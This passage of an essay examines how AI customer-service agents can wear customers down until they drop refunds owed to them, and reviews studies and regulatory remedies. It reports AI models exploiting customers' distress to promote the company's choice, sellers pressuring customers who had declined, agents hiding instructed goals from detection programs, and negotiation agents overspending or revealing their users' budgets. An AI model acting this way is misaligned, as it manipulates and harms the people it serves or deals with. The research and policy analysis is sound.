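Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the company's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never complied, so this behavior is avoidable. But this test also looked only at single replies, and the researchers didn't test whether customers would follow the advice.

Most multi-turn tests are short. *CogManip* (2026) scores 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies in four-turn conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran six-turn conversations with ten models and found that the models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations that looked for it. In that test the simulated user puts pressure on the model, whereas a test for attrition needs the model to put pressure on the user.

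The most relevant test of persistence comes from sales. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers return up to two more times to simulated customers who had already declined. Most of the researchers work for the company Bairong, and they trained their own customer model on more than 8,000 sales conversations. In English, a second approach by one seller, Doubao, lowered its score by 0.34 points out of 10. In one conversation, a customer asked for time to think, the agent responded with a limited-time discount and a warning about scarcity, and the customer refused outright.

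When GPT-4o played the customer, it stayed polite under this pressure and the damage didn't show. A company that tests its agent on such a polite customer could conclude that pressure does no harm. The choice of customer also changed the sellers' rankings. Across 15 sellers, the correlation between scores with the two simulated customers was only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

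### Separating fatigue from time cost

To find out whether people give up from fatigue or to save time, researchers would have to vary the length of the exchange and how much the customer's time is worth independently of each other.

They could extend the experiment suggested earlier, in which volunteers with a real $40 claim get an offer of $15 after either 5 or 50 minutes, and everyone knows that holding out will take 20 minutes more. Half of each group would also earn $10 for those 20 minutes if they stay. The results might look like this (invented figures):

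| Share accepting $15 | Offer after 5 minutes | Offer after 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for the extra time | 30% | 45% |
| $10 for the extra time | 10% | 25% |

Paying people for their time reduces acceptance by 20 points at either length, so the time they lose by staying affects whether they accept. The longer exchange raises acceptance by 15 points whether or not they are paid, and fatigue is the obvious explanation. If acceptance were the same at both lengths, there would be no sign of fatigue.

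Several things could spoil the result. Someone who has spent 50 minutes may not believe the promise of only 20 more, so the researchers should guarantee the payment themselves. They should also stagger the start times so that every offer arrives at the same time of day, because an hour at 10 p.m. may be worth more to someone than an hour at 9 p.m. Anger could hide the effect of fatigue by making people refuse a bad offer they would otherwise accept. The study would need about 160 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 45%.

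### Records only the company has

Outsiders can time calls, save transcripts and collect complaints. They can also make test claims, although a paid tester has little reason to give up. For the rest, they need the company's records:

- every claim, including those people started and dropped, with the amount the company owed
- the times of hang-ups, transfers and requests for a human
- the agent's instructions, tools and refund limits, and the dates when they changed
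- the results of any tests that compared versions of the agent
- staff targets and contracts with suppliers

The agent's instructions can be hard to infer from its conversations. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to examine conversations, and these were fairly good at recognising when an agent was exploiting a customer's situation. They could also usually tell when the company had told the agent to promote something. But when the instructions told the agent to hide its goal, the programs did little better than guessing, although training on examples of hidden goals helped a lot.

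In the US, the FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions about their practices, even when it doesn't suspect a particular violation. The CFPB can examine the large banks and debt collectors it supervises. Someone who sues can request records during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In the EU, national consumer authorities can demand documents and make test purchases under a cover identity.

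For cancelled bookings, a regulator could start by comparing the list of customers whose bookings the company cancelled with the list of refunds it paid. Anyone who was due a refund but never received one is a possible case of attrition, including people who gave up before the agent asked for their name.

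## Ways to limit the advantage

If a regulator finds that hundreds of customers are giving up on refunds a company owes them, it can restrict what the company's AI agent does, make delay more expensive for the company, or make it easier for customers to keep pursuing their claims.

### Rules for the agent

The simplest rule is that the agent must stop when someone says no. A company can enforce this in ordinary code outside the language model. Once a customer turns down an offer, the program deletes the other offers from the model's instructions, so the model has none left to make.

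An honest seller probably loses little by stopping once a customer declines. One of Su and colleagues' AI sellers even scored worse after going back to customers who had declined. On a cancellation line, though, an extra offer costs only a few cents and can pay for itself even if almost everyone refuses it. Few companies will give up these offers voluntarily.

A company could also argue about what counts as a refusal, since "not today" might mean "no" or "ask me tomorrow". Or its agent could ask a question instead of making an offer, like the "before you go" replies that kept people in the conversation longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A limit of one offer per call would be harder to evade and would give the company a reason to make its best offer first. Some customers would still lose out, such as someone who refuses 10% off and never hears about the 30% she would have taken.

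Another rule would require the agent to keep a record of each claim, so that nobody has to start again. In the invented audit of a refund line, 130 of the 310 people who gave up did so when the agent asked for the same receipt twice. The customer should get a copy of the record, because the company could otherwise lose it when that suited it. Even with a shared record, the agent could ask for a different document each time. A full record can also hurt the customer, because the company can see how long she held out last time and how little she settled for.

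The most direct change is to let the agent pay valid claims in full. The agent in that audit left $37,200 of valid claims unpaid. If 50 false claims had arrived along with the 1,000 valid ones, an agent that paid everyone would have lost $6,000 to the false claims. A regulator should easily prefer the smaller loss, but the company won't, because it would have to pay both sums. Fraud would also grow once people learned that the agent paid everyone, so the agent should check the company's own booking records before paying.

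The developer of the underlying model can also set limits, regardless of what the business using the model wants. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's choice in Jiang and colleagues' test. But training a model to refuse manipulation would do little to prevent attrition, because a polite request for a receipt looks harmless in any single conversation.

### A pause before the deal is final

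In September 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, stopped car dealers from selling guaranteed asset protection insurance on the spot. This insurance covers the gap between what a motor insurer pays for a stolen or wrecked car and what the owner paid or still owes for it. It was poor value, since insurers had paid out only about £10 in claims for every £100 of premiums. Dealers now have to give the buyer written information and wait two clear days before they complete the sale, although a buyer who wants the insurance sooner can contact the dealer the next day.

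*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the change cut dealers' sales by 16% to 23% and benefited consumers by £26 million to £28 million a year. Firms paid a one-off £5 million to £8 million, then about £1 million a year. The FCA had expected sales through dealers to fall by up to 32.5% and separate sellers to take up to 40% of the market, but their share rose only from 6% to 8%. Most of the people who changed their minds seem not to have bought the insurance at all.

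The FCA called the pause "deferred opt-in", and its default is what matters. A buyer who does nothing for two days ends up without the insurance, whereas with a cooling-off period she would keep it. A refund agent could similarly pay the woman her $40 that night and leave the other $80 open unless she confirmed the next day that she accepted $40 as final. She then couldn't lose the rest by agreeing while tired.

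The evaluation can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the written information, and it doesn't show whether buyers had been tired. A pause might also work less well against AI. A car salesman has other work to do, but an agent could call every undecided buyer as soon as the two days ended, at about 5 cents for a one-minute call.

### Automatic compensation in UK telecoms

Since April 2019, large British broadband and landline companies have automatically paid customers for late repairs, missed engineer visits and late starts to a new service. Customers have to report a lost connection, but they don't have to ask for the money. The scheme is voluntary, and the rates rise with inflation. *Quicker complaints resolution and more money in your pocket* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, lists the current rates as £10.34 for each day a repair is late, £32.31 for a missed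 appointment and £6.46 for each day a new service is late.

Before the scheme, customers had to chase the company, and only about 15% of those who complained got a refund, according to Morning Star's *New compensation for bad broadband*. Ofcom's *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020) compares the results:

| | Six months before the scheme, all companies | July to December 2019, five companies |
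|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About £8 million | £20.7 million |
| Number of payments | About 540,000 | About 596,000 |
| Average payment | About £15 | About £35 |

So the scheme mainly gave each person more money. It probably also reached a larger share of those with a problem, because late repairs were becoming rarer and because the earlier count includes repairs finished within two working days, for which the scheme pays nothing.

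By the end of 2024, the scheme covered 91% of broadband customers. Companies paid £63 million that year, down from £67 million in 2023, and Ofcom's *Telecoms companies up their game on complaint handling* (2025) attributes the fall to fewer things going wrong. That explanation is only partly convincing, because payments for late starts rose from £38.8 million to £41.6 million while the number of late starts fell by 13.2%, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026). Inflation explains only part of the difference, so the remaining delays must have been longer.

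ITPro's *Ofcom reveals automatic compensation for ripped-off broadband customers* reported that Ofcom had expected payouts of £142 million a year. Better service may explain much of the shortfall, but the published totals don't show how many owed payments companies failed to make.

Some payments certainly went missing. Over six months, Openreach, which runs the network most of these companies use, wrongly marked 3,226 of one company's late repairs as exempt. It later compensated the companies, but one of them planned to give its share to charity because it couldn't work out which customers to pay. Some companies stopped paying after 60 days without giving the warning the rules require. Staff at another company used ordinary gatekeeping, telling callers to ask Ofcom for the money.

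The scheme can also penalise people with little free time. A customer who turns down the first available repair appointment may lose the compensation, even if she couldn't get off work. ISPreview adds that the payments push up bills and discourage small providers from joining.

Making companies compensate customers for one kind of delay doesn't prevent them from causing others. Virgin Media has belonged to the compensation scheme from the start, yet Ofcom fined it £28 million in 2026 for making it unnecessarily hard for customers to cancel between January 2022 and September 2024. According to Choose's *Ofcom broadband complaints reach record low*, customers faced long waits and repeated transfers.

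Ofcom chose problems that it could clearly define and measure. A similar scheme would suit refunds for bookings that a company cancels, because the company's records show the cancellation, but it would not suit disputes about whether a hotel room was dirty.

### Deadlines and suppliers' pay

A stronger rule would make the company pay any claim it hadn't refused, with a reason, by a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, a customer who never followed up on her claim would still get her money. The company's obvious response would be to have software refuse every claim on the last day, so the rule would also have to require a specific reason for each refusal and give the customer a free independent review. The rule could be harsh on a small business whose owner is ill when a false claim arrives, which is a good reason to apply it only to large companies.

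Someone also has to check that companies meet the deadline. The energy supplier OVO failed to pay a winter rebate to more than 11,000 customers by the legal deadline of 31 March 2024. They received it in November 2025, and OVO is paying them over £2.7 million in redress, according to the regulator Ofgem.

UK telecoms customers have a weaker right. Since April 2026 they have been able to take an unresolved complaint to an independent dispute scheme after six weeks instead of eight. But they still have to apply, so some will presumably give up at that point instead.

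A company that buys its AI agent from a supplier can also tie the supplier's fee to whether valid claims get paid. Suppose the supplier earns $1 for each valid claim that its agent pays and loses $3 for each one still unpaid after 90 days. If the agent paid 690 of 1,000 valid claims and people abandoned the other 310, the supplier would owe the company $240. If people abandoned only 120, the supplier would earn $520. The contract would also need a penalty for paying false claims, or the supplier would approve everything.

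This could fix indifference but not obstruction, because a company that profits from abandoned claims has no reason to sign such a contract.

### Agents that work for the customer

If the woman had her own AI agent, it could wait on hold for her, send the receipt a third time and call back the next day. An AI that only gave her advice might help her avoid a bad settlement, but she would still spend the evening on these tasks herself.

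People seem to prefer advice, though. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

- **An adviser** suggested a move, which the player could change.
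- **A coach** commented on the move that the player had planned.
- **A delegate** made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. In an earlier study, groups with no AI captured about 54% of the possible gains. Groups with access to delegates captured about 8 percentage points more, though the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for three comparisons. Advisers and coaches made no clear difference. Yet 44% of players said they would choose the adviser next time, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

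The AI's suggestions were good, but people often changed or ignored them and went back to cautious trades. People also had only 60 seconds a turn, and the AI used about ten of them, which left little time to consider its advice. The experiment suggests that many people would want to approve each step, which would require them to stay near the phone. It doesn't show whether delegates win refunds, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

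If the company also has an agent, the outcome depends on the quality of both agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle with each other over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1 met, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. The discount fell to 3.0% when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced the buyer, and rose to 17.4% when it replaced the seller instead.

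The two weakest buyers paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and the weakest seller received 14% less. Expensive property dominates those averages, so they are a poor guide to small purchases. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, which puts consumers at a disadvantage. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Changing the seller's model shifted the discount by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

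Some agents also disobeyed their users. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a phone and the agent agreed to pay $900. Other agents revealed their budget to the seller and then paid more than the list price. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

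A gap also appeared between newer models trading real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell for them in December 2025. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

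People didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for the stronger agent's deals. A customer whose agent keeps failing to get refunds may likewise assume that nobody could have gotten them.

### Who gets a good agent, and who may refuse one

At $3 an hour, a good agent costs little for one claim, but providers may not sell it by the hour. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that providers might offer a limited free version and a better one by subscription. If the subscription cost $20 a month, the agent would have to win two extra $120 refunds a year to pay for itself. People who rarely have disputes wouldn't buy it, so a consumer group or a bank might be a better provider.

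Companies could also offer their customers free agents. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes people borrow at a bowling alley. Such an agent would have the best access to the woman's booking, but the company she is arguing with would control the agent. An outside agent would be more loyal to her, but the company might slow it down or eventually allow access only through its own agent.

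Companies have some good reasons to be wary of an AI caller, because it may not represent the account holder and a thief could use the same software. A fair rule might let an account holder register an agent once, with proof of identity, and then require the company to deal with it.

Cheap agents could also flood companies with baseless claims, as has happened to some tribunals. Shahidi and colleagues describe a charge that websites can already impose on automated visitors, so that those who create traffic pay for it. A refund line could charge an agent $1 per claim and return the dollar if the claim was valid. That would deter mass filing, provided the company wasn't the sole judge of which claims were valid.

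### The $120 claim with different costs

An agent would help the woman even if the company didn't respond to it. In the first version of her example, two 40-minute calls were worth making at $20 each, which left her $16 better off on average. If her agent costs $3 an hour, each call costs $2 and four are worth making. Her chance of a refund rises only from 42% to 49%, but her average gain rises to $53, mostly because she no longer spends her own time on the calls.

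The change is larger in the contest where each side waits for the other to quit. The table keeps the 1% chance on each side of never giving in:

| What changes | Her hourly cost | Company's hourly cost | Who gives in at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | $3 | She does, 98% of the time |
| Her agent does everything | $3 | $3 | Neither |
| Her agent also needs six minutes of her time an hour | $6 | $3 | She does, 90% of the time |
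| The company pays a $27 hourly fine to the state | $30 | $30 | Neither |
| The company pays her $13.50 an hour | $16.50 | $16.50 | Neither |
| The company pays her $20 an hour | $10 | $23 | The company does, 93% of the time |

Compensation needs to be only half as large as a fine to make the two sides' costs equal, because it raises the company's cost and lowers hers. If she spends 40 minutes a day on the claim, $13.50 an hour comes to $9 a day, less than British companies pay for a late repair. But she has to receive it whether or not she wins, because if the company owed it only after giving in, giving in would become more expensive every day and the company would have more reason to hold out.

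A company could easily undo the benefit of her agent by texting her a code every half hour or insisting on hearing her voice. In the model, demanding even six minutes of her time is enough to bring back most of the immediate surrenders.

Making the hourly cost equal for both sides doesn't get a customer the $120 refund a company owes her. If each side uses an agent that costs $3 an hour, the contest lasts about 20 hours on average and each side spends $60. She wins the $120 half the time, so on average she gains nothing, and the two sides' combined $120 goes to the companies that sell computing. If an hour costs each side $30, the contest lasts about two hours on average and each side still spends $60. Bargaining over a split isn't much better, since two equally patient sides would divide the refund roughly in half, although all of it is hers.

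A stubborn agent would help a customer more. If companies thought that half of all customers' agents would never drop a valid claim, and both sides had equal costs, companies would give in at once 98% of the time, counting ordinary and stubborn companies together. Companies could respond by building more agents that can't give in. If half the agents on each side couldn't give in, a quarter of disputes would never end.

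The model puts no limit on such exchanges and leaves out the burden on everyone else who uses the same phone lines and computers. In the 2025 haggling experiment, some buyers' agents similarly kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one. The researchers stopped any negotiation that reached 30 rounds and counted it as no deal. That is harmless when someone is buying a phone, because both sides keep what they had. In a refund dispute, "no deal" means the company keeps the $120. Any limit on how long two agents can argue therefore needs a rule about who gets the money when the limit is reached, such as paying the customer unless the company convinces an independent reviewer that it owes her nothing.
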